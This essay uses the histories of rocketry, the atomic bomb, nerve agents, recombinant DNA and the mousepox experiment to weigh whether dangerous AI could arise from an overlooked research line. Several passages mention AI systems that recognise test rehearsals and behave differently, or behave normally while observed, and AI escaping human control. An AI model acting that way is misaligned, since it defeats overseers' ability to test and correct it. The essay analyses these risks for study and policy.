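On 16 March 1926 Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which flew for two and a half seconds and rose about 12 metres. He worked mostly with a few assistants and kept many of his results to himself, so he had less influence on what followed than the German enthusiasts. They had read a 1923 book on space travel by Hermann Oberth, formed a society in 1927 and launched small rockets from a disused army site in Berlin. One of them was a student, Wernher von Braun. The German army, which the Treaty of Versailles had barred from building long-range guns, hired him in 1932.

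His team first flew the V-2 successfully in October 1942, and Germany began firing it at London and other cities in September 1944. It killed thousands of people, and thousands of prisoners died in the camp and factory where Germany made it. The V-2 weighed about 12.5 tonnes at launch and 3.8 tonnes without its propellant, and its exhaust left at roughly 2.1 km/s. With these figures, the rocket equation gives a speed of 2.5 km/s, but gravity and air resistance cut that to about 1.6 km/s.

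British experts had trouble believing in the V-2, Germany's long-range rocket. Their own military rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, and some early estimates put the German rocket's weight at 60 tonnes or more. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued in 1943 that the objects in reconnaissance photographs were probably dummies. These doubts were partly sound reasoning about solid-fuel rockets, but the V-2 used liquid fuel. A safety researcher who judges the danger of AI only by what language models can do might make the same mistake.

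Whether the dangerous rocket came from the hobbyists or from the older military line depends on which rocket one means.

| Weapon | Link to amateur liquid-fuel rockets | Link to gunpowder rockets |
|---|---|---|
| V-2, 1944 | Close, through some of the same people | Very little |
| R-7, the Soviet missile that also launched Sputnik in 1957 | Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had led an amateur group in Moscow | Very little |
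| Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, 1962 | Guidance and other engineering from the liquid-fuel programmes | Solid fuel, but with new chemistry |

The V-2 burned liquid fuel, unlike the solid-fuel rockets that armies had used for centuries. But all the long-range nuclear missiles that the United States now keeps ready burn solid fuel, which is easier to store and quicker to fire. Their propellant owes much to Jack Parsons, a self-taught chemist in a student rocket group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who mixed asphalt with an oxidiser in 1942. The older solid-fuel technology became dangerous again after someone changed one of its essential ingredients.

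This history supports Byrnes's claim that a small, ridiculed line of research can produce the dangerous machine. It gives less support to his timetable. The V-2 first flew successfully sixteen years after Goddard's first flight and ten years after the army hired von Braun. Thousands of people worked on it, and the smaller rockets that led up to it flew progressively higher and further. Byrnes allows at most two years and 30 person-years for the comparable stage in AI. Ryan Greenblatt's prediction that poor versions will come well before good ones fits rocketry better. But this is only weak evidence about AI, because rockets, unlike software, are slow to make and often explode.

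The later history of space travel shows that fast progress can stall when funding falls. Carlini points out that NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Someone extending that trend in the mid-1960s might have expected bases on the Moon. Within five years the share had fallen by half, and after 1972 nobody walked on the Moon for more than half a century. The programme stalled because the government had bought fast progress with a great deal of money and landing on the Moon did not pay for itself, not because it hit a physical limit. AI companies also spend heavily, but customers already pay them tens of billions of dollars a year, so a similar collapse is less likely.

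### Airplane makers and rocket parts

In their 2026 conversation, Liron Shapira suggested to Byrnes that AI had reached the stage of flight within the atmosphere. Airplanes work very well and improve every year, but they need air to push on, so they can't leave the atmosphere as a rocket can. Similarly, language models might become excellent at what people already do, while a different kind of AI that learns from results could go far beyond it. Shapira thought the airplane stage might bring a few good years of obedient "geniuses", with the economy growing at perhaps 9% a year instead of 3%.

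Byrnes liked the comparison and added a warning. He thinks researchers are already publishing parts of the next kind of AI, and that others dismiss this work because it does not improve language models. He compares it to inventing a better heat tile for spacecraft, which does not improve airplanes and leaves the inventor with nothing to sell.

The *New York Times* editorial of 1920 is an example of people judging a rocket as if it had to push on air. But people in aviation did find uses for rockets. From 1939 the US Army Air Corps supported the Caltech group because it wanted small rockets to help heavy airplanes take off. Later, airplane companies built many of the large rockets. Convair made the Atlas missile, and Boeing, North American and Douglas each made a stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. If AI follows this pattern, the next kind of system could be very different from a language model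 and still come from one of today's AI companies.

Byrnes's warning also has a logical gap. A new idea may fail to improve language models because it belongs to a better kind of AI or because it is a bad idea, and most new ideas are bad. Goddard could tell good ideas from bad ones before he had a useful rocket. He measured exhaust speed on a test stand, and Tsiolkovsky's equation relates exhaust speed to the speed a rocket can reach. Researchers have no comparable agreed measure for brain-like AI.

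The best candidate may be how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Byrnes told Shapira that language models train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, and that he expects the next kind of AI to need far less. Researchers could measure that on small systems long before those systems were useful. But he thinks it is more important that a system can work things out without any examples, as the first mathematicians did, and it is much harder to see how to test a small system for that ability.

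### Understanding before building

"The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue by Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018, takes place in a world that has airplanes but not Newton's mechanics. Alfonso thinks a pilot can aim a "spaceplane" at the Moon and adjust on the way. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, replies that nobody knows how to plot a course to the Moon, and that a rocket pointed at it will not arrive. She is right, because the Moon moves about 260,000 km during a three-day flight and gravity bends the rocket's path the whole way.

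Her institute studies a question that looks irrelevant, namely how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon with a cannon. Beth agrees, but says the existing mathematics of cannonballs makes the question precise enough to answer. In the real world Newton answered it. The ball stays up if gravity bends its path exactly as much as the Earth curves, so *v*²/*r* = *g*, and

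*v* = √(*gr*) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Adjusted slightly for height, this is the orbital speed used above. The answer is the same whether the vehicle burns powder, kerosene or hydrogen, so Beth can work on it before anyone has a design. Yudkowsky believes alignment has questions like this, whose answers would apply to both language models and brain-like systems. Beth says she aims to raise the chance of success above roughly zero and doesn't expect mathematics to guarantee it.

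The dialogue is better as an explanation of a research programme than as evidence for it. Readers side with Beth because they know that calculus and gravity are waiting to be discovered. Nobody knows whether alignment has a similarly compact theory. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newton's mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from enough, since engineers also needed advances in chemistry, materials and precision machinery. By 1930 much of this groundwork existed, but rocketry itself was in its infancy. Even with a complete theory, the Soviet Union's Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 km in January 1959 because its upper stage burned for the wrong length of time. Luna 2 hit the Moon that September.

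Aviation is the obvious counterexample to the idea that theory must come first. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew an airplane without much theory in 1903, the same year that Tsiolkovsky, who had not built a rocket, published his equation. Engineers at the time calculated lift with a constant of 0.005 that dated from the eighteenth century. The Wrights' early gliders lifted much less than this predicted, and the brothers worked out that the true value was about 0.0033, a third lower. They then built a small wind tunnel and measured about 200 model wings. In Patel's debate, the character who believes in scaling makes a similar point about steam engines, which inventors built about a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics.

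The Wrights were still careful. The Roots of Progress' *Lessons from the Wright Brothers* describes how Otto Lilienthal's death after losing control of his glider led them to treat control as the main problem. They worked on control for years before adding an engine. They flew gliders as kites from the ground, and when they went up themselves, they stayed low over soft sand. Samuel Langley, who had more money, worked on power first, and his airplane fell into the Potomac.

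People can learn to control a machine without a good theory if they can test the important parts where failure does little harm. Kites and wind tunnels worked because air flows over a small wing in much the same way as over a large one. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that a weak AI is a poor model of a superintelligence, because a superintelligence will have options the weak AI never had. *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* similarly criticizes plans to use each generation of AI to help align the next. It describes an imaginary space agency that has only wooden rockets and no idea what material would survive the flames, but reports good progress because it has moved from maple to oak. With a theory of heat, the agency could calculate how far short oak falls, but alignment researchers have no such calculation for their methods.

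### First attempts

Yudkowsky returned to rockets in April 2023, when SpaceX's first full Starship test ended in an explosion. He wrote that anyone whose most powerful rocket doesn't fly and land perfectly the first time is not qualified to run an AGI company, and that no other human is either. He meant that a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody to try again, and that a species that could get something so new right on the first try would find Starship easy. Many readers took his remark as criticism of SpaceX.

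Paul Christiano thought the conclusion did not follow even if aligning AI and launching Starship were equally hard. SpaceX chose to risk an explosion because that was cheaper than avoiding one, so the failure is weak evidence of what the company could have done with more care. The relevant question is how much more a first-time success would cost. Companies can manage an extra 10%, but they have a problem if the cost doubles, and if it rises tenfold, somebody has to solve a hard political problem first. He also objected that the argument conflates having no chance to experiment with having no chance to retry after the final failure.

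The first crewed Moon landing illustrates his distinction. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin could not have tried again after a crash, and they succeeded the first time. But five unmanned Surveyor probes had already landed safely, and two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 km of the surface, so only the last part of the descent was new.

A company could rehearse the release of a superintelligence in a similar way, with weaker systems and closed environments. But an AI that recognises a rehearsal may behave differently in it, as models already do in some tests, whereas the Moon's gravity was the same for Surveyor as for Apollo 11. Christiano's cost estimate therefore depends on whether researchers can build rehearsals that a capable AI cannot tell from the real thing, or learn enough from its internal workings that they don't need such rehearsals.

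## Nuclear weapons as a comparison

Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb thirteen years later. Many of the scientists' papers, letters and telegrams from those years survive, so historians can check whether experts could have identified the dangerous line of research in advance.

### Rutherford's proton beams

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester. At his laboratory in Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split light atoms by firing protons at them. A split atom released far more energy than the proton had carried. But according to *The Times*, as quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011) on the physics blog Backreaction, Rutherford said that this was a very poor way of producing energy and that anyone who looked for power in it was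 "talking moonshine".

He was right about proton beams. A lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts (eV) when a proton splits it. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, and most protons lose their energy to the surrounding electrons. At 500,000 eV, roughly one proton in a hundred million splits a nucleus, so the average return is 0.17 eV per proton. The machine therefore used about three million times as much energy as it released, and a bigger machine of the same kind would not have closed that gap.

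James Chadwick announced the discovery of the neutron in February 1932, from Rutherford's laboratory. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. A. F. (1933), reporting on the Leicester meeting for *Nature* in *Atomic Transmutation*, called hopes of atomic power "the merest moonshine" but was certain that the neutron would be a powerful tool for research. Physicists had already found the particle that would make atomic power possible, but hardly anyone made the connection.

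The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* confirms that he feared the release of nuclear energy before people had learned to live in peace. That fear is a reason not to treat an expert's public dismissal as a full account of what the expert believes, though it does not prove that Rutherford misled anyone.

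### Szilard and the wrong elements

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in London. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he was waiting at a traffic light on 12 September when he thought of a chain reaction. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the number of neutrons would keep growing. He saw at once that this might produce either industrial power or a huge explosion.

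Szilard did not know of any element that would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in March 1934 and spent years testing candidates, including beryllium and indium. Leading British physicists thought his proposal unworkable, and *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) confirms that the mechanisms he was then considering would not have worked. In December 1938, after disappointing results with indium, Szilard suggested that the British Admiralty drop the patent.

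He had not yet tried uranium. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been firing neutrons at it since 1934 and splitting its nuclei, but thought they were making new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but she had no proof and few people paid attention. In December 1938 Fermi collected a Nobel Prize, partly for discovering the supposed elements. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process they called fission.

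### How a chain reaction grows

Whether fission could sustain itself depended on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If a reaction starts with *N*₀ neutrons, then after *n* generations it has

*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a small difference in *k* has an enormous effect.

| *k* | Neutrons after 100 generations | Neutrons after 1,000 generations |
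|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | Less than 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | 21 million |

Each fission of uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, but many escape or end up in nuclei that do not split, so *k* can easily fall below 1.

The first reactor, which Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago, passed the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942. Below that threshold, a pile of uranium and graphite multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The team measured this multiplication as they added layers and used it to predict which layer would start the reaction.

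Fermi's team let *k* reach only about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, appear seconds after the fission that causes them. Without this delay, the reaction would have doubled about once a second. This safety margin occurs naturally, but the team had to know about it.

### From fission to the bomb

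| Date | Event | Years before the first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| February 1932 | Chadwick announces the neutron | 13.4 |
| September 1933 | Szilard thinks of a chain reaction | 11.8 |
| 1934 | Fermi's team splits uranium without realising | About 11 |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium | 6.6 |
| March 1939 | Groups in Paris and New York show that fission releases neutrons | 6.3 |
| Early 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argue that a bomb is practical | About 5.4 |
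| December 1942 | First reactor | 2.6 |
| July 1945 | First bomb test | 0 |

The discovery of fission made the danger much easier to see. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds that only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before that discovery. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of one within about a week.

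Physicists still did not know whether anyone could build a bomb. In May 1939 a French physicist published an estimate that it would take about 40 tons of ordinary uranium. Early in 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Their figure was too low, but it was close enough to make a bomb look practical. They reported it to the British government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing it.

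The next obstacle was separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, had said that this would require turning the United States into one huge factory. He was broadly right about the difficulty but overestimated the effort required. At its peak, the American project employed about 125,000 people, or only 0.2% of the national workforce.

### Could experts have named the line?

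In 1933 an expert could reasonably have said that nuclei contained enormous energy and that proton beams would not release it usefully. The expert could have named uranium fission only by a lucky guess. Even Szilard, who had the right general mechanism and thought about it for five years, looked at the wrong elements.

Rutherford's mistake resembles concluding that "the danger is distant" because "language models will never be AGI". He gave a sound reason why one method would fail, but it had little bearing on other methods in the same field. Chemists made the decisive discovery with a modest source of neutrons, not a larger version of the Cambridge machine, and the huge machines came later, once physicists knew what to build.

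The comparison is less useful as an argument against the view that language models will be dangerous. Proton beams were millions of times too inefficient in 1933, and nobody had used them to do anything dangerous. Language models have already broken into well-defended simulated networks and found flaws in cryptography. The history shows that a neighbouring method can overtake the leading one, but it gives no reason to think that today's leading method is as hopeless as proton beams were.

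The comparison does support the idea that an important discovery can go unnoticed in existing results. *Foom & Doom 1* addresses the objection that a chain reaction could not have come much earlier, because physicists first had to understand the nucleus. Byrnes replies that a similar gap in understanding might now be delaying the next kind of AI. Fermi and others misread their own experiments for four years, which makes this more plausible. But it is easy to suggest a gap in understanding for any unsolved problem, and the physicists of 1938 did not know they had such a gap.

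By early 1939 experts knew which line of research might lead to a nuclear weapon, but they disagreed about how seriously to take it. Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that it was conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions. When Fermi put the chance at about 10%, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Ord reports the same confusion about what counts as conservative at a 2015 conference on AI safety. AI researchers thought it meant assuming that progress would not be faster than expected, while safety researchers thought it meant assuming that it would be.

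### Szilard's preparations

Katja Grace later examined Szilard as a possible model for people preparing for AI and found a mixed record, in a case study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Szilard was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and that such a weapon might matter in the war with Germany. He gave his patent to the Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, but the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it, and it is unclear which of the two he wanted.

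In 1935 Leo Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His colleagues disliked the idea. He revived it on 2 February 1939 in a letter to Joliot-Curie in Paris, saying he might later send a telegram asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No telegram came for weeks, and on 18 March the French team published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

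The exact number of neutrons released per fission was still secret. In New York, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to delay his paper. Physicists in Washington and Britain also promised to delay publication, and even Bohr went along. Joliot-Curie refused because he doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement, and because his team had read a news release that wrongly suggested an American group had already published the same discovery. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. As Weart describes, scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

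One refusal was enough to defeat the secrecy plan. If ten groups each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a discovery secret, the chance that all ten would keep it secret would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a thousand groups, each would have to be 99.9% reliable to give about the same chance. Secrecy would therefore be much harder for AI if thousands of small groups could make the crucial discovery.

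Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had changed people's minds. He withheld his own paper on reactors, persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay one on what was later called plutonium, and helped keep Fermi's measurements of carbon secret. By summer, a committee of American physicists was vetting papers on fission before journals printed them. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on using it in reactors, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

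Weart thinks that publishing the carbon results might have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists did publish accurate results and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may not have mattered much, because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

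Only some of Szilard's preparations helped once fission was discovered. His years of work on particular elements were mostly wasted, but his plan for sharing results was ready because it did not depend on which element was used. He had also thought about the consequences for so long that he could act within weeks. Someone preparing for an unknown kind of AI might likewise gain more from working on institutions and general principles than from guessing at its design, though Szilard's plan still failed its first serious test.

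### How unusual the jump was

People often cite the atomic bomb as an example of a sudden leap in technology. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) measures the leap in explosive power per kilogram. Between gunpowder and 1942, a span of about 1,100 years, the best explosives improved roughly 3.6-fold. An early atomic bomb was about 2,500 times better than the best of them. If progress had continued at the old exponential rate, that improvement would have taken

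1,100 × ln(2,500) / ln(3.6) ≈ 7,000 years

The figure depends on how one draws the earlier trend, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change, still gets more than 3,000 years with other reasonable assumptions.

Explosive power per dollar did not clearly jump. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,000 in 1920. By 1946, the same explosive power from one additional atomic bomb cost about $17,000, or $111,000 including a share of the whole project's cost. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. They suggest that a new kind of AI could likewise be a huge leap by one measure, such as how much it learns from each example, without at first being cheaper to build or run.

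AI Impacts attributes the leap to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) warns against confusing this leap with the sudden change in a single pile when it passes the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares an AI that improves itself to such a pile, with *k* as the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

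But *k* need not stay constant for AI. Suppose it starts at 1.10 and falls by 0.01 with each generation as the easy improvements run out. The number of improvements per generation would grow by only about 70% before starting to shrink. The analogy shows how a small change could have a very large effect, but not that AI will pass such a threshold or stay above it.

Spending also rose suddenly. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a leap may have attracted the funding. There was little point in spending a small amount every year on a weapon that would not work until someone had spent a great deal.

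### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light ones. Physicists were already considering a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1942, before they had a working reactor. The United States tested one in 1952, and a bomb it tested in 1954 was more than a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The atomic bomb remained necessary as a component of the more powerful fusion weapons that followed it. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear explosion*, every fusion weapon so far has used a fission device to start the reaction, and a weapon that used fusion alone remains hypothetical. This is a closer connection than language models would have with a new kind of AI that they invented but were not part of.

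The AI counterpart of the hydrogen bomb would be a system that plans and learns in a new way but needs a language model inside it, perhaps for knowledge of the world. Asking whether it descended from language models would be a bit like asking whether a hydrogen bomb is a fission weapon. It would be more useful for regulators to ask whether anyone could build it without a language model. Controls on bomb-grade uranium and plutonium also restrict hydrogen bombs, because nobody can make one without a fission device. If a dangerous new AI needed a leading language model, controls on those models would restrict it too.

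Byrnes's brain-like AI would be more like a pure fusion weapon. It would need no language model and very few chips, so those controls would not cover it. A successor can depend on its predecessor, as the hydrogen bomb depends on the fission bomb, but that dependence comes from the physics of fusion, and nobody has found a comparable fact about intelligence.

### Scarce material and calculable thresholds

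Most of the effort to build the bomb went into factories and materials. Ord estimates that the American project took about 220,000 person-years, roughly two-thirds of them in construction, and that scientific research made up only 8% of the cost. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. That control could not last because uranium is common in lower-grade ores, but turning uranium into bomb material still requires large facilities that are hard to hide.

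Advanced chips might play a similar role for AI if dangerous systems need huge amounts of computation. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card is enough, no scarce resource would slow the process. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum came only a little over a year after the discovery of fission, and most of the next five years went into making a bomb possible in practice. Without that industrial stage, the history would look more like the sudden arrival Byrnes predicts. It would still not match his estimate of at most 30 person-years, since between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the bomb, according to an estimate Ord cites.

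Before they had a working reactor, physicists could also use measurements of how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite to calculate whether *k* would exceed the threshold of 1. AI researchers have no equation for the point at which a system could escape human control, and they do not know which quantities would go into such an equation.

The same advantage helped when Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and he agreed. But secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work, and later calculations about hydrogen bombs could be badly wrong. The 1954 test released three times the energy its designers had predicted, because an ingredient they expected to add nothing added a great deal, even though they had spent years on the theory of such weapons and had already tested some.

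## Chemical and biological research as comparisons, and what comparisons can show

Several dangerous discoveries in chemistry and biology came from people who were trying to protect crops or study genes. These cases are a better test than the atomic bomb of whether useful research can turn dangerous when nobody working on it intends that, because the people who built the bomb were trying to make a weapon.

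### Nerve agents from pesticide research

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was looking for new pesticides when a spilled drop of one of his compounds made him ill. A 1935 regulation required the company to report such discoveries to the German War Office, according to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*. The compound was tabun, the first nerve agent, and Schrader's team later found more toxic ones, including sarin.

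Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun but did not use it in the Second World War. Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer report in an appendix to *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010), edited by Jonathan Tucker, that the Allies learned of it only when they came across filled munitions near the end of the war. In 1984, Iraq became the first country to use nerve agents in war, according to the article *Nerve agent* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

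McLeish and Balmer also describe how Britain found the next generation of nerve agents. After the war, government scientists at Porton Down studied the German agents, but by early 1952 their advisers expected little from further variations on them. Officials had already asked chemical companies to report unusually toxic compounds, but this had produced little. Then a subsidiary of the chemical company ICI discovered a pesticide that later proved too dangerous for farmers to use. Porton Down obtained it, probably in late 1952 or early 1953, and one adviser called it "an entirely new lead" in a field that had seemed exhausted. In 1957 the US Army chose a related compound, VX, for large-scale production.

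The danger came from outside the main work of both groups. Military laboratories made small improvements to the weapons they had, while the breakthroughs came from civilian chemistry. The pesticide companies treated compounds that were very poisonous to people as failures. One company told the government that high toxicity was "the signal for doing no further work on the subject". A chemist might reply that the pesticides and the weapons were closely related and belonged to a single line of research.

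McLeish and Balmer stress that the pesticide did not become a weapon automatically. Officials wrote to dozens of companies for information, set up a code system to protect trade secrets, and said they needed the information to plan protective measures, an explanation McLeish and Balmer call disingenuous. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, puts more weight on the knowledge itself, arguing that any deep enough understanding of nature can be used for harm as well as good. The two views are compatible, since chemistry made the weapon possible but someone still had to search for it. AI could make that search much easier. In the 2022 drug-design experiment, researchers only had to reverse what the program was rewarded for.

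Companies drop a pesticide that poisons farmers because it is a bad product. But a language model that is good at finding flaws in software is usually a better programming tool as well, so its developer has a commercial reason to keep improving the dangerous ability. This makes the main line of research more likely to produce the danger in AI than it was in pesticides.

No early precaution in Germany suited the hazard, and the reporting rule sent the discovery straight to the military. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles new discoveries better because it bans all toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes. It therefore covers a new agent as soon as someone develops it as a weapon. McLeish and Balmer prefer this approach to lists of substances, which inventors can get around. AI developers can get around a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in the same way.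 But a rule about purposes would do little to prevent loss of control, because a developer can cause that without intending harm.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA technology combines genes from different organisms. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed the basic method in 1973, and it soon allowed bacteria to make human insulin. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg and including Cohen and Boyer, publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. They worried that laboratory bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumours, and then escape, though no such accident had happened.

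About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on each experiment's estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US government issued guidelines the following year and later relaxed them as the work continued without the feared harm. The precautions may have prevented some accidents, but the safety record after the rules were relaxed suggests that the scientists had overestimated the danger.

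The organisers chose not to discuss biological weapons. In the 1980s, as Tucker describes, the Soviet weapons programme used recombinant DNA to make germs more virulent and more resistant to antibiotics. The scientists of 1974 had foreseen one of the dangerous products, but they expected it to come from an accident. Stronger laboratory rules in California would not have stopped a secret programme in a country that had already signed a treaty against biological weapons. The weapons work also needed no new line of research, since it used the same methods that produced insulin.

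People who want a pause in AI development can fairly cite Asilomar as evidence that competing scientists can stop before anyone gets hurt. Leo Szilard's earlier attempt to keep nuclear results secret failed because one laboratory refused. The biologists had an easier task because they were pausing for only months and could publish everything. They also already had the method, so they could list the experiments they wanted to postpone, but nobody could write such a list for a kind of AI that no one has invented. Asilomar is a precedent for acting soon after a new method appears. Acting then would help with the brain-like AI Steven Byrnes describes only if it took longer than he expects to go from unimpressive to superintelligent.

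### The mousepox experiment

Ron Jackson, a virologist in Canberra, began work in 1988 on a virus that would make rabbits infertile. Cohen (2002), in *Designer Bugs*, recounts that he switched to mice and mousepox because the rabbit genes he needed were hard to get. By January 1998 he and the immunologist Ian Ramshaw had a virus that sterilised most of the females they tested in one strain of mice, but it failed in two others. They altered it to work in a more resistant strain and injected ten mice. All ten died within two weeks, although these animals could normally survive the deadliest known mousepox. Later that year the team found that the altered virus could also kill vaccinated mice.

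Mousepox does not harm people, but it is related to smallpox, and Jackson and Ramshaw saw at once that someone might try something similar with the human disease.

Two Australian safety committees reviewed the project in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the team mentioned in its proposal that the virus might kill the mice, but called this unlikely because the animals were resistant. Tucker says in a footnote that the result was predictable in retrospect, because a relevant paper had come out three years before the team published. The dates weaken that criticism, since the paper appeared in the fifth issue of a journal's 1998 volume and the first mice had died in January 1998.

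The laboratory had locked doors, protective clothing and an air system that kept the virus in. These precautions suited an infection that might spread to other mice, but they could not contain the knowledge of what the team had done. After some debate, the researchers published in early 2001. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government thought publishing was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen.

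*Dual-use decision making* says policymakers became aware of the problem in biology with that publication. Ten years later, two teams deliberately altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. This time a US advisory board was ready to consider misuse, and *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. But the teams had already done the work, and both papers appeared in 2012 after the board had seen revised versions.

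The mousepox experiment is most useful for thinking about AI as an example of a small change to a familiar system producing a result that the researchers had considered and dismissed. Thane Ruthenis similarly worries that an engineer could make one change to a language model and still think of it as a language model. Jackson found out within days because the mice died, but an AI that had become dangerous might behave normally while it was being observed.

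### How people choose their comparisons

Writers on AI mostly pick historical cases that are dramatic, and surprises are more dramatic than slow, expected developments. Suppose that only 20% of dangerous technologies came from an unexpected line of research, and that writers mention all of those but only a fifth of the others. The share of surprises among their examples would be

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

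A reader who took the examples as a fair sample would think surprises almost three times as common as they are.

Lists of dangerous technologies also leave out the research that produced nothing dangerous. If 10 of 100 leading lines of research become dangerous, and 20 of 2,000 obscure ones do, then two-thirds of the dangerous technologies come from obscure lines. But any particular obscure line has only a 1% chance of becoming dangerous, compared with 10% for a leading one. Someone could therefore agree with Byrnes that the danger will probably come from outside the leading approach, and still be right to doubt any given proposal for replacing it.

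The choice of reference class, the group of cases to which AI is said to belong, can matter even more. Ajeya Cotra has compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul its owner as an adult. One critic asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. Each comparison shows that an outcome is conceivable, but gives no reason to think that outcome is the one to expect from AI. A more careful method is to collect all the relevant cases before looking at how they ended, though people would still disagree about which cases are relevant.

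The legal researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons. He warns that picking one hides the others, and that a comparison can leave out an important feature of AI or suggest one it lacks. The choice can affect policy. People who see AI research as open science tend to want results published, and so do people who compare it to computer security, where publishing a flaw helps others repair it. But Maas points out that society may have no quick repair for some weaknesses AI could exploit. Metaphors have a limited effect, though. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured it.

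### Possible and likely

A single case can refute the claim that something can't happen, as the atomic bomb refutes the claim that a real danger would always be obvious to experts in the leading method. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the bomb would never go off and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. But Leahy's mistake doesn't show how often experts are wrong about such things. Estimating that would also require counting the proposed weapons that experts correctly dismissed, and few people remember those.

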